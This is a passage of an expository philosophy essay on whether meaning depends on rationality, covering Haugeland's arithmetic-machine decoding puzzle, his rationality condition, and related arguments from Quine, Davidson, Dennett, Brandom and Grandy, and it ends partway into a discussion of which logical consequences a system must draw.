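# Rationality as a condition on meaning: obvious consequences, subsidiary goals and the removal of inconsistency

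## What does it mean for an interpreted system to make sense?

To interpret a system is to assign meanings to its states or outputs systematically, so that they make sense together. People interpret one another's speech, undeciphered scripts, animals and computers. In each case, a great many assignments are possible but nearly all are useless, and philosophers of mind and language have long asked what makes some of them good. One influential answer is that a good interpretation must treat the system as at least roughly rational.

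In *Semantic Engines*, the American philosopher John Haugeland (1981) gave this answer a form that applies to machines as well as people. The essay introduces a collection on cognitive science, the family of disciplines that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. On that view, an intelligent being, human or artificial, manipulates symbols by rules that do not depend on what the symbols mean, yet the symbols still have meaning. Haugeland asked what justifies interpreting them one way rather than another. He began with arithmetic, where truth is enough to identify the right interpretation, and then asked what must replace truth as the test when a system does more than state facts about numbers.

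### Marks moved by form alone

A token is a mark or state that a system handles by its form alone, whatever it may mean, such as a chessman, a peg, a numeral on a page or a pattern of voltages. A formal system is a kind of game with tokens, defined by its tokens, a starting position and the moves that each position allows. Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, in which the player jumps one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole, removes the neighbour, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. The colour and price of the pegs don't affect the game, and neither does the weather. Each peg is clearly either in a hole or not, and a player can tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things.

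Since nothing else counts, a game can stay the same even when all its materials are replaced. Haugeland describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets, in which the player moves dominoes between the baskets in threes, according to the letters and numerals on their faces. Its positions and moves match those of peg solitaire one for one, though the two games look nothing alike.

School algebra belongs in the same class. Its tokens are formulas, its starting position is a set of given formulas, and a move is to write down another formula that the rules permit. One rule lets the player remove the same addend from both sides of an equation. The player can apply it by matching shapes, without knowing what the letters stand for. In a later book, quoted in Indiana University's *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'*, Haugeland warns that "reading" a token means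 only telling it apart from other tokens by type and position, and doesn't imply understanding it. On this account, a computer is a physical device that makes such moves by itself.

Algebra, unlike solitaire, has an interpretation, which is a systematic assignment of meanings to a system's tokens, states or outputs. Numerals stand for numbers, but a knight in chess stands for nothing outside the game. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* explains that the knight still has a significance of sorts, because the rules give it a characteristic move. Under an interpretation, strings of numerals have content. The content of a state or output is what it expresses or is about. Because it has content, a state or output can be true or false or, if it is a command or a wish, fulfilled or unfulfilled.

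Nothing so far guarantees that the formal side of the tokens is related to their meaning. Truth-preserving rules connect the two. Rules are truth-preserving under an interpretation if, whenever all the tokens in a position are true under that interpretation, any token the rules allow a player to add is also true. If the starting tokens, the axioms, are true, then every addition must be true as well, because each draws only on the axioms and earlier additions. A device that starts from true axioms and follows such rules without regard to meaning will therefore print only truths. Haugeland calls this kind of device a "semantic engine", a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

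That definition needs the words "under an interpretation" because the same rule can preserve truth under one interpretation and not under another. Suppose a rule for strings such as "5 # 3 = 8" swaps the numerals on either side of the # sign. If # means addition, the rule yields "3 # 5 = 8", which is also true. If # means subtraction, the rule turns the true "5 # 3 = 2" into the false "3 # 5 = 2".

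### Fifteen tokens and a trillion codes

The designer of a calculator picks the interpretation first and then finds rules to suit it. In Haugeland's puzzle, the machine comes first and the interpretation has to be found. Someone comes across a machine of unknown origin that prints strings of the ten numerals, the four signs of operation and the equals sign. One string is "= 5 = 1 ÷" and another is "7 1 ÷ 9 2 ×". On the usual reading, these strings, which Haugeland calls "arithmetic salad", are not equations and so are not even false.

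The usual reading, however, is only a habit, and the strings could be in code. If the fifteen marks stand for the fifteen familiar items in some shuffled order, there are 15! = 1,307,674,368,000 possible codes, or about 1.3 trillion. Haugeland tries out two of them:

| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | + | - | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
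| Scheme A | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Scheme B | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To decode "= 5 = 1 ÷" under Scheme A, one replaces each "=" by 9, the "5" by a division sign, the "1" by an equals sign and the "÷" by 8. The result is 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which is false. Under Scheme B the same five marks give 1 + 1 = 2. The machine's six specimen outputs all go the same way:

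| Output as printed | Under Scheme A (false) | Under Scheme B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| = ÷ 3 - 1 - 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| + 1 - 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| 8 4 - 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

(The printed essay has 94 × 40 in the fifth line, a slip: the scheme yields 94 × 4.)

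The usual reading breaks the grammar of arithmetic, while Scheme A produces well-formed equations with wrong answers. The Open University text, which sets a similar puzzle with fourteen letters, treats these as two kinds of nonsense. Haugeland gives less weight to the difference and considers the output under Scheme A still salad, though in the format of equations.

A single line would have settled very little. More than two billion of the possible codes make "= 5 = 1 ÷" true, including codes in which it means 3 × 3 = 9, 7 − 7 = 0 or 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Six lines narrow the choice because each mark has to keep its meaning from one line to the next, but more than one code still makes them all true. If five and six are exchanged in Scheme B, so that "+" means six and "0" means five, the third line becomes 6 = 4 + 7 − 5 and the fifth becomes 10 = 15 − 5. The other four lines don't change, and all six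 are still true. Deciding between the two schemes would take a seventh line.

The requirement that marks keep their meanings also rules out a trivial way to make any machine truthful, which is to announce that whatever it prints means "1 + 1 = 2". That announcement assigns nothing to the individual marks and is not systematic. Stevan Harnad's *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* makes the general point that some things cannot be systematically interpreted at all, so being interpretable is a real property of a system and not just something the interpreter grants it.

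### Why the true reading is the better one

Almost anyone who looks at the two columns will prefer Scheme B, and Haugeland gives three reasons for thinking this preference is sound. One is that such schemes are rare. Nothing in the marks themselves makes one scheme better than another, so a scheme worth adopting must have something to distinguish it from a trillion competitors. A scheme that turns the outputs into truths stands out because the alternatives yield mostly gibberish.

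Rarity alone would not show that the scheme has anything to do with numbers, so Haugeland points to the inferences it supports. A person who trusts Scheme B can learn facts about numbers from the machine, and can use facts about numbers to predict what it will print. Suppose it has printed "7 4 0 1" and has one mark to go. The shapes alone give no basis for predicting that mark. Under Scheme A, the fragment means "1 × 4 =", but the machine's lines come out randomly false under that scheme, so knowing the right answer doesn't help. Under Scheme B, it means "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be "×", which means three. The rival scheme with five and six exchanged gives "9 − 5 =" and predicts "-", the mark for four, so this line would break the tie between it and Scheme B.

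He thinks the most important reason is that to interpret something is to make sense of it. If the system still produces nonsense, which includes wild falsehoods, once interpreted, the attempt to interpret it has failed.

That last step may look too quick. Why should constant random falsehood count as nonsense and not simply as a great deal of error? Consider what a defender of Scheme A would have to maintain: that "9" means three, and that the machine is very bad at arithmetic. But to be wrong about three, the machine's mark must have some tie to three in the first place. The natural tie would be that the mark behaves among the outputs as three behaves among the numbers, so that, for instance, adding it to itself gives the mark for six. Under Scheme A nothing of the kind holds. With every such pattern gone, the claim that "9" means three, as opposed to seven or the moon, has nothing left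 to support it. An occasional false line is another matter, and Haugeland allows for it, because a large body of true lines fixes what the marks mean and the false one is then intelligibly false. (A designer's intentions might tie the mark to three by another route. The puzzle leaves this out by supposing a machine that somebody merely finds.)

The argument depends on the falsehoods being random. If a machine's sums always came out one too high, it would print "2 + 2 = 5" and "3 + 4 = 8". Every line would be false, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the outputs and recover the correct sums. If we took its "=" to mean "is one less than", every line would be true. Random falsehood defeats an interpretation, but Haugeland's reasoning doesn't support the stronger claim that a system must be mostly right about everything to mean anything.

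### Where truth is not enough

In arithmetic, truth is enough for an interpretation to make sense, because the system does nothing but state truths. Meaningful tokens are mostly used in other ways. Questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false, and even for statements, truth is only part of what matters. Suppose someone asks a machine for the capital of Illinois. "It is Springfield" and "I don't know" would both be sensible replies. "It is Chicago" is false, but it makes far more sense as a reply than a correct sum would. An interpretation that had the machine answer every question with a truth of arithmetic would be hopeless, even though every answer would be true.

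Haugeland therefore falls back on the looser notion of making sense. He knows of no satisfactory account of it and doubts that a precise definition is possible. Philosophers have proposed rough prerequisites, often called "principles of charity", which he considers a misnomer. One prerequisite is still that simple, uncontroversial statements be true. A few philosophers, including Donald Davidson, are inclined to stop there, but Haugeland adds four more conditions.

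The condition philosophers discuss most is rationality. Another is a reliable connection to the world through what he calls transducers, the counterparts of sense organs and muscles. When a sensor adds a token that the interpretation treats as a report, the report should normally be correct, and when a token is interpreted as a decision to do something, the effectors should normally produce that action. If the system regularly registers a token interpreted as "a flaming giraffe" when a rabbit runs past, the interpretation is probably wrong.

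The remaining conditions apply to systems that converse. Such a system should be cooperative in roughly the sense of the philosopher of language Paul Grice, which means that it should answer the question asked, keep to the topic, and give a suitable amount of information in a suitable manner. It should also respect what J. L. Austin called felicity conditions, the preconditions for doing things with words, such as making a promise or an offer. For example, a speaker cannot properly promise the impossible, propose marriage to their own spouse, or offer to sell Mars.

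All these conditions tolerate exceptions. A few violations make a speaker look foolish, or perhaps dishonest. If violations are widespread, the overall pattern of outputs makes no sense, and the interpretation must be rejected. The same is true in the arithmetic case, where scattered errors are intelligible because the outputs around them make sense, but past some point too little sense is left to make the errors intelligible. Nobody has said where that point lies, and Haugeland does not claim to.

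### The rationality condition

A commitment is anything a system accepts, wants or intends according to some interpretation of it. This section uses that neutral word because "belief" would prejudge whether a machine can have beliefs. Haugeland's rationality condition, stated in terms of commitments, has three parts.

1. Obvious consequences of the system's present commitments should be relatively easy to evoke from it as outputs, or to get it to add to its commitments. This covers common-sense inferences of all kinds as well as logically valid ones.
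2. Given the facts, goals and attitudes it already has, the system should form subsidiary goals and attitudes (a subsidiary goal is one adopted because achieving it serves another), and it should be able to solve suitably simple problems.
3. The system should tend to root out tensions and incompatibilities among its commitments, for example by altering or dropping one of those that clash.

Haugeland himself does not separate the first two parts, and treats forming goals as another sort of common-sense inference. Separating them is useful because a step towards a goal and a step towards a conclusion can go wrong in different ways. Consequences must be "relatively easy" to evoke, which does not mean that the system has already drawn them. Problems must be "suitably simple". The system need only tend to remove tensions, and may fail to do so on any given occasion. Haugeland concedes that the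 notion is "not very precisely defined", and he offers no test for what counts as obvious, simple or tense.

The third part requires more than consistency. Commitments are consistent if they can all be true together or, for aims, all be fulfilled together. Someone who accepts that the shop is open and also that it is shut has inconsistent commitments. Someone who is convinced that a colleague is honest, but also accepts several awkward facts about the missing money, may have commitments that could all be true even though some are evidence against others. "Coherence" is the broader term for the fit among commitments that all three parts of the condition describe.

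Haugeland calls rationality "loosely analogous" to truth-preservation, but the two conditions differ in what they require. Truth-preservation only forbids rules that lead from truths to a falsehood, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. The rationality condition requires a system to draw some conclusions. It also requires the system to remove tensions, which means taking something back. The arithmetic machine has no counterpart to that, because in the logical systems that Haugeland takes as his model, a move only adds tokens and the stock of claims never shrinks.

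Haugeland does not argue for the rationality condition at any length. He says it is clear that rationality "in some such sense" is an important factor in making sense. This is weaker than a strict requirement, and the essay does not say whether excellent sensors could make up for a system's poor rationality. Anyone who wants the stronger claim, that there is no content at all without some rationality, would need to find an argument for it elsewhere. Haugeland also acknowledges a practical difficulty. A designer of arithmetic machines knows what property the rules must have. For a system that is supposed to talk or act sensibly, the corresponding property would be something like what he jokingly calls "nonasininity-preservation", and he ranks the problem of saying what that is among the deepest that cognitive science faces.

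### Sentence, speaker and belief

Suppose that a screen shows the words "Springfield is the capital of Illinois". One can ask whether the sentence has a meaning, whether the system that produced it means something by it, and whether the system believes it. The answers can differ. The sentence would have the same meaning in English if the wind had scratched it in sand. An atlas that contains the sentence means nothing by it, though the author of the atlas did. A liar who says that the capital is Chicago means something by her words but does not believe what she says. A dog may believe that there is food in its bowl without having any sentence for it.

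The arithmetic puzzle concerns what the printed lines mean, and leaves open whether the machine means anything by "1 + 1 = 2". Few people would say that a pocket calculator does. The usual explanation is that a calculator's meanings, like those of writing or smoke signals, are borrowed from the people who interpret them. Haugeland contrasts this with "original intentionality", intentionality being the philosophers' term for being about something. He reasons that, magic aside, the difference must lie in how an object is built and what it is disposed to do in its surroundings. Unlike a book, which does nothing in response to its own text, a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and revise them in response to counter-evidence. He takes this to suggest that the opinions really are the robot's own.

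He offers this as a challenge to the sceptic to say what more is needed, not as a proof. (His own later answer was a capacity for responsibility that he called "giving a damn", which *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies to language models.) But the robot behaves much as the rationality condition describes. Acting on an opinion usually means forming subsidiary goals based on it, and giving it up under contrary evidence is a way of removing a tension. This is why the condition bears most directly on what a system means and believes, whereas an English sentence can keep its meaning however irrational its source, because a community of speakers maintains that meaning.

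Arguments about language models often treat the three questions as one. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five standard positions. They differ on whether bare models or chatbots trained on feedback have any semantics, whether that semantics consists in inferential links among expressions or in reference to things, and whether any reference comes from causes inside or outside the system. Someone could take a side on each of these points without having a view on whether a chatbot believes what it writes.

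## Why would meaning depend on rationality?

Haugeland thought rationality clearly matters to making sense, and left others to argue for it. The main arguments come from W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. They don't all reach the same conclusion, because "meaning depends on rationality" can express two claims. The evidential claim is that coherence is good evidence that an interpretation is right. According to the constitutive claim, being rational to some degree is part of what having content is, just as having three sides is part of being a triangle.

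The difference matters in extreme cases. Suppose that no interpretation of a system makes it even roughly coherent. If coherence is only evidence of content, other evidence, such as the system's wiring or history, might still show that its states have content, but if the constitutive claim is true, they have none.

### A contradiction or a bad dictionary?

Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) begins with radical translation, his term for translating a language without the help of dictionaries, bilinguals or related languages. The translator can watch what happens around the speakers, and can put a sentence to them to see whether they assent or dissent.

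Suppose she has learned the local sentences for "It is raining" and "The fire is lit", and the local word for "not". She hears someone link the two sentences with the word "ko" (an invented word) on a wet day beside a lit fire, and she writes down "and". Later a speaker assents to "It is raining ko it is not raining". According to her dictionary, that is a plain contradiction. Before she concludes that these people accept contradictions, she can test "ko" again with short sentences:

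| "It is raining" | "The fire is lit" | Expected if "ko" is "and" | Expected if "ko" is "or" | What speakers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assent | assent | assent | assent | assent |
| assent | dissent | dissent | assent | assent |
| dissent | assent | dissent | assent | assent |
| dissent | dissent | dissent | dissent | dissent |

"Or" fits every row, whereas "and" fails in two. The wet day by the fire belongs in the top row, where both words give the same verdict, so the mistake was easy to make. With "or", the supposed contradiction becomes "It is raining or it is not raining", which nobody would deny.

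The table applies Quine's own criteria. A word expresses conjunction if people assent to the compound always and only when they would assent to each part. It expresses "or" if they dissent from the compound always and only when they would dissent from each part. He limited the tests to short sentences because people get muddled by long ones. His target was the doctrine of "prelogical mentality", the idea that some peoples accept contradictions as true, which the anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had put forward and eventually gave up. The argument can be set out like this:

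1. If a translation has speakers assenting to an obvious contradiction, then either they really accept it or the translation is wrong.
2. Beyond a certain point, silliness in a speaker is less likely than a bad translation.
3. So an obvious contradiction counts against the translation.

Quine thought we reason this way about speakers of our own language too. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume he means yes in one sense and no in another. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig traces the principle of charity to Quine's maxim that startlingly false assertions probably "turn on hidden differences of language".

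In this form, the argument supports only the evidential claim. Its second premise compares two likelihoods, and one can dispute that comparison in a particular case. At first, a dictionary entry rests on a few observations and may easily be wrong. After thousands of successful exchanges, the entry for "and" has a lot of support, and a stray contradiction may be better explained as a slip by the speaker. Our estimate of how silly speakers are likely to be also comes from experience with people, so it would carry less weight with a machine of unknown origin.

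An interpreter can also go too far in making a speaker consistent. Quine mentions that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied by translating the same term differently from one occurrence to the next. An interpreter who may do that at will can make any speaker consistent, just as one who may read every printed line as "1 + 1 = 2" can make any machine's output true.

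Quine also had a reason to think that accepting basic logic is more than evidence of what a speaker means. People learn words such as "and" and "all" only from the sentences that contain them, since there is nothing to point at. If speakers dropped a basic law of logic, the truth or falsity of so many of these sentences would become unsettled that the word would have no stable use left to give it its old meaning. This supports a constitutive claim, but only about logical words. Even among these, Quine found behavioural criteria only for words like "not", "and" and "or". He could not extend them to "all" and "some", because the truth of "All rabbits are timid" depends on which objects "rabbit" applies to, and he argued that patterns of assent and dissent don't settle that. A system could meet all his criteria without ever drawing a common-sense inference or pursuing a goal.

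### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson adopted Quine's starting point and enlarged the task. In what he called radical interpretation, the interpreter begins without knowing what speakers believe, want and intend or what their words mean, and has to work out all of it. He had everyday speakers in mind as well as remote peoples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a Davidsonian theory of meaning as one that would apply equally to speakers in the field and in line at the supermarket.

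Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe a circle in interpretation. The interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, but needs to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes. For example, a speaker might hold "Gavagai", a sentence invented by Quine, true whenever a rabbit runs past. The sentence may mean that there is a rabbit, but if the speaker believes that rabbits are ghosts, it may mean that there is a ghost.

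Davidson assumed that an interpreter can detect which sentences a speaker holds true before knowing what any of them mean. He called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", belief and meaning, and the interpreter observes only their joint effect. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, explains that Davidson adapted his solution from Frank Ramsey's work on decisions. Whether someone takes a bet depends on how much she wants the prize and how likely she thinks she is to win it. Ramsey found a way to hold one factor fixed and solve for the other. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed by assuming that speakers mostly believe what is plainly true around them. If they hold a sentence true when and only when it is raining nearby, she takes it to mean that it is raining. Once she has worked out some meanings, she can attribute mistaken beliefs to a speaker wherever that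 makes better sense of the speaker.

The resulting theory must give the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. For instance, "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time. Since there are infinitely many sentences, the theory must derive these conditions from the meaningful parts of each sentence. As with the codes for Haugeland's arithmetic machine, a word can't change its meaning from one day to the next just because that would make Kurt right.

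The assumption that gets the interpreter started is Davidson's principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find the interpreted party largely consistent and largely right. Ludwig distinguishes two parts, as Davidson himself did in later work. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter treats speakers as largely rational in what they think and do. Under the principle of correspondence, she treats their beliefs, particularly those about their surroundings, as largely true. (When Haugeland counted Davidson among those who are inclined to stop at truth, he left out the first part.) Davidson's argument then runs as follows:

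1. Which sentences speakers hold true depends on both what they mean and what they believe.
2. An interpreter who starts out knowing neither can discover them only by assuming that the speakers are largely consistent and largely right.
3. Such an interpreter could, in principle, discover whatever any speaker means and believes.
4. So all speakers are largely consistent and largely right.

The third premise is the main problem. Without it, the argument supports a method for interpreting people but no conclusion about what belief is. Ellis searched Davidson's writings for a defence of the step from the interpreter's method to the nature of belief, and concluded that the little support he found already presupposes the importance of interpretation. Davidson's main reason was that language is by nature public, so other people must be able to work out what a speaker means. Ludwig replies that a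 language could serve for communication if speakers with similar beliefs and vocabulary could interpret one another, even if not every possible interpreter could understand it in every circumstance.

One can also resist the second premise. Real interpreters know more than Davidson's does, because they usually deal with members of their own species, who have similar bodies and live in similar places. They therefore have some idea of what others are likely to be thinking before anyone speaks. Colin McGinn, whose views Siantonas (2023) discusses in a doctoral thesis on interpretation, proposed that interpreters must take people to trust their own experience. But he added that someone who systematically distrusted it could exist, even though no one could interpret them. On this view, there could be content that no interpreter could find.

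Correspondence is the part of charity more open to objection. Philosophers have traditionally supposed that a person thoroughly deceived by a demon could reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything around her. McGinn's example was a brain in a vat, whose experiences come from electrodes. If its remark "There is a round red thing before me" always coincides with a particular electrical pulse, Davidson's method seems to make the remark a true one about the pulse. McGinn found this implausible and took the remark to be a false one about a red thing. But someone who agrees with McGinn can still accept the principle of coherence, the part of charity that resembles Haugeland's rationality condition.

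Davidson's view still has defenders. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, accepts that charity is "not optional" and looks to the philosopher Stanley Cavell for a possible explanation.

### What makes a belief the belief it is

Another of Davidson's arguments relies less on what an interpreter could discover. It concerns what makes one propositional attitude different from another. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so.

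Ludwig observes that we would not say someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless they also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, that desks are solid, and so on. Some of these beliefs come with the concepts of a gun or a drawer. Others concern the particular desk, for example that it is larger than its drawer. Holism about attitudes is the view that attitudes come only in such networks, so nobody could have just one belief.

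The members of the network are connected logically and practically. The essays in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004) use the example of a belief that it is about to rain. It would be much less plausible to call a state that belief if it didn't tend to make someone who wanted to stay dry act accordingly, such as by carrying an umbrella. It would also be hard to recognise the state as that belief in someone who accepted that whenever it rains, it pours, but didn't expect a downpour.

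Now suppose we remove the connections one at a time. First the person leaves her umbrella at home, although she wants to stay dry. We can still say that she believes it's raining and has had a lapse, perhaps because she is absent-minded. Then she agrees that rain makes the streets wet but expects them to stay dry. Then she hangs out the washing, and a cloudless afternoon doesn't surprise her. By this point, it's hard to say why her belief is about rain rather than about today being Tuesday. The claim that "9" means three under Haugeland's Scheme A failed for a similar reason.

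Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Part of what makes an attitude the attitude it is, and not another, is its logical relations to other attitudes.
2. An attitude cannot in general lose these relations and remain the same attitude.
3. So a system whose states generally lacked such relations would have no attitudes.

This supports the constitutive claim, which Davidson accepts. He calls rationality, in this basic sense, "a condition of having thoughts at all". He does not say exactly which relations are essential. He writes that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality, and that nothing settles in advance which departures from them we will be able to understand. So the strongest argument for Haugeland's rationality condition has the same vagueness that he admitted in the condition. The argument also doesn't rule out every inconsistency. Davidson allows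 that someone can believe a thing and also believe its negation, so long as she doesn't put the two together.

An agent might need some coherence without needing to be largely rational. Ludwig concedes that cases like the gun in the drawer don't by themselves rule out an agent who has many inconsistent beliefs or reasons badly most of the time. To support the stronger requirement, he asks us to imagine someone becoming steadily more incoherent overall. He thinks we become less and less sure that we are dealing with an agent at all, though "agent" is vague and there is no sharp point at which it stops applying. A critic could accept this as a description of how we apply the word, but reply that a clearer account of belief might lead us to apply it differently.

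One can also question how much the logical relations between attitudes contribute to their content. Davidson mentions causal relations to objects and events in the world first, and relations to other attitudes second. If causal relations were enough, so that a belief was about rain because rain reliably caused it, a thoroughly incoherent thinker might still have beliefs about rain. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attack the holism directly.

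### Predicting what a system will do

Dennett approached the question through the use we make of beliefs and desires. Ludwig gives an example of a prediction they make possible. In theory, you could work out where someone's body will be at noon tomorrow from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, but nobody could do this in practice. If you know that he intends to meet you for lunch at the faculty club, the prediction is easy.

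Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. She first attributes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires, given those beliefs. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. An opponent who knows nothing about its program can often predict its next move by asking what a good player would do in its position.

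The argument needs the assumption of rationality because a belief and a desire don't predict behaviour on their own. Suppose that the computer aims to win and has registered a threat to its queen. We can predict its next move from this only if it tends to respond sensibly to threats. So the first premise is that attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour only if the system mostly does what it rationally should. The second is Dennett's claim that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. Together they imply the constitutive claim that a system must be largely rational to have beliefs. The second premise is needed because the first shows only that attributing beliefs to an irrational system would be useless, and the attribution might still be true.

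One objection to the premise about prediction is that people also predict irrational behaviour. A casino owner may expect a customer who has just seen red come up five times to bet on black, although past spins don't affect the next one. Perhaps, then, prediction needs only regularity, and rationality is just one kind. But the owner also assumes that the customer wants to win, can tell red from black, and will put his chips where he means to. His mistake helps her predict his behaviour because the rest of what he does is sensible. This reply works only if the premise requires people to be rational overall, rather than requiring every predicted action to be rational.

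The premise about believing is more controversial. The same strategy works, in a small way, on a thermostat, which we can treat as "wanting" the room to be at twenty degrees. Dennett was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs of a very limited sort. Someone who finds this absurd will say that belief requires more than predictability, and the extra requirement may not involve rationality.

### A place among reasons

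Sellars and Brandom began with what it takes to make a claim. Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. Both make the same sounds in response to the same objects. But the person can treat her report as a reason for saying that the thing is coloured, and as ruling out the claim that it is green all over. If she learns that the lighting is odd, she can withdraw the report. The parrot can do none of this. According to inferentialism, which Sellars developed and Brandom built into a general theory, this difference matters because a claim gets its content from its role in inference.

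Brandom describes that role in terms of commitment and entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to it and to its consequences. She is entitled to the claim if she has adequate reasons for it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "Commitment" is narrower here than in Haugeland's condition, because Brandom's speakers take on commitments in front of one another and keep score of who has taken on what.

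The resemblance to Haugeland's condition is still close, since consequences correspond to its first part and incompatibilities to its third. Sellars also included action. He distinguished three kinds of move: into language, as when someone sees a red thing and reports it; within language, as when she infers that it is coloured; and out of language, as when she decides to do something and does it.

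The argument for a link with rationality is:

1. The content of a claim consists in what follows from it, what would justify it, and what it excludes.
2. To grasp a content, a system must be able, at least to some extent, to tell good moves among claims from bad ones in practice.
3. So a system without any such ability grasps no content and claims nothing by the sounds or marks it produces.

If the premises are true, the conclusion is constitutive. The relations in the first premise concern what speakers ought to infer, which is not always what they do infer. Suppose someone says that the ferry leaves on Tuesday and, a minute later, that no ferries run this week. We can criticise him for contradicting himself, which he could not have done if his mistake had deprived his words of content. The argument therefore shows that content requires standards of good inference, but the phrase "at least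 to some extent" leaves open how well an individual has to meet them. A very poor reasoner might still count as making claims because other speakers hold him to their consequences.

A critic can also question the first premise. The parrot example shows that making a claim about red things takes more than responding to them, but not that the claim's content consists in inferences. The word "red" might be about red things because it is causally connected to them, while a speaker needs inference to understand the word. A parrot's squawk and a person's report could then be about the same thing, and rationality would be a condition on understanding instead of on meaning.

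### Truth or intelligible error?

An interpreter who looks for truth and one who looks for reasonableness will sometimes disagree. Richard Grandy (1973) used such cases to argue for what he called the principle of humanity, a rival to the principle of charity. As Siantonas formulates it, we should translate others in whatever way best fits the hypothesis that they believe and desire as we do. This means asking what we would think in their position and expecting them to make any mistake we would have made there.

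In Grandy's case, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking a martini but is not a philosopher. Out of sight in the garden, a philosopher is also drinking a martini. An interpreter who aims to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible should take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul has never seen that man and doesn't know he is there. Surely he is talking about the man in front of him and is wrong about his profession. The principle of humanity gives this answer, because in Paul's place we could easily misjudge someone we were looking at, but we would have no thoughts about a stranger in the garden.

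The case is decisive against a principle that simply maximises truth, but it is less clear that it counts against Davidson. Siantonas points out that, as early as 1973, Davidson allowed for "intelligible error" and recognised that some mistakes are more likely than others, and that he came to speak of optimising agreement rather than maximising it. An interpreter who follows this version of charity can agree with Grandy about the martini.

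Davidson thought that a false belief needs many true ones around it to fix what it is about, and he questioned whether people in antiquity who supposedly believed that the earth was flat were really thinking of the earth. Siantonas takes him to imply that nobody has ever believed it, and objects that he should have considered what evidence people had. Before anyone had compared the stars visible from distant places, it was reasonable to believe that the earth was flat. Aristotle argued against people who held this view, naming Anaximenes and Democritus among others. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter can say that people who believed this were talking about the earth and got its shape wrong, as we might have done in their position.

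Humanity therefore allows more falsehood than charity does, but it still requires attitudes to fit together. Grandy thought the purpose of translation is to predict behaviour, and that a translation is useless for this if it connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way too bizarre for us to follow. Siantonas illustrates the point with two bridegrooms. One wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We can guess that he will dance anyway. The other wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots at goal. We have no idea what he will do, and should suspect the translation.

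Grandy's principle works by analogy with ourselves, so it is most useful for interpreting creatures like us. An interpreter can imagine arriving at a party and mistaking a stranger for a philosopher, but she may have little idea what she would believe if she had a bat's senses or no body at all. When such a system seems to be in error, she cannot easily tell whether the error is understandable given the system's position or whether her interpretation is wrong.

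## Which consequences are obvious enough that a system must draw them?

The first part of Haugeland's rationality condition is that the obvious consequences of a system's commitments should be relatively easy to evoke. A consequence is obvious if it follows from those commitments by a step so easy that failing to take it casts doubt on the interpretation. This definition doesn't specify which steps are that easy. An interpreter can't identify them by logic alone either, because logic doesn't distinguish between a one-line inference and a thousand-page proof.

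### Between everything and nothing

No finite system could store everything that follows logically from what it accepts. "It is raining" entails "It is raining or the moon is made of cheese", "It is raining or seven is even", and so on for every sentence that could follow "or". Logicians call accepting all such consequences deductive closure, and an agent that achieves it is logically omniscient. De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, recount Gilbert Harman's objection that anyone who tried to believe all these consequences would waste limited memory on trivia.

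Many consequences are also too hard to find. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, remarks that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who is less than ideally rational, and that an ideally rational agent would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on sight. If having commitments required being committed to everything that follows from them, nobody would have any commitments.

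Requiring no inferences at all is no better. De Benedetto and Marra borrow an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone near a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. We expect her to leave. If she never put any two beliefs together, she might just as easily stay, and attributing the two beliefs to her would not help us predict what she will do.

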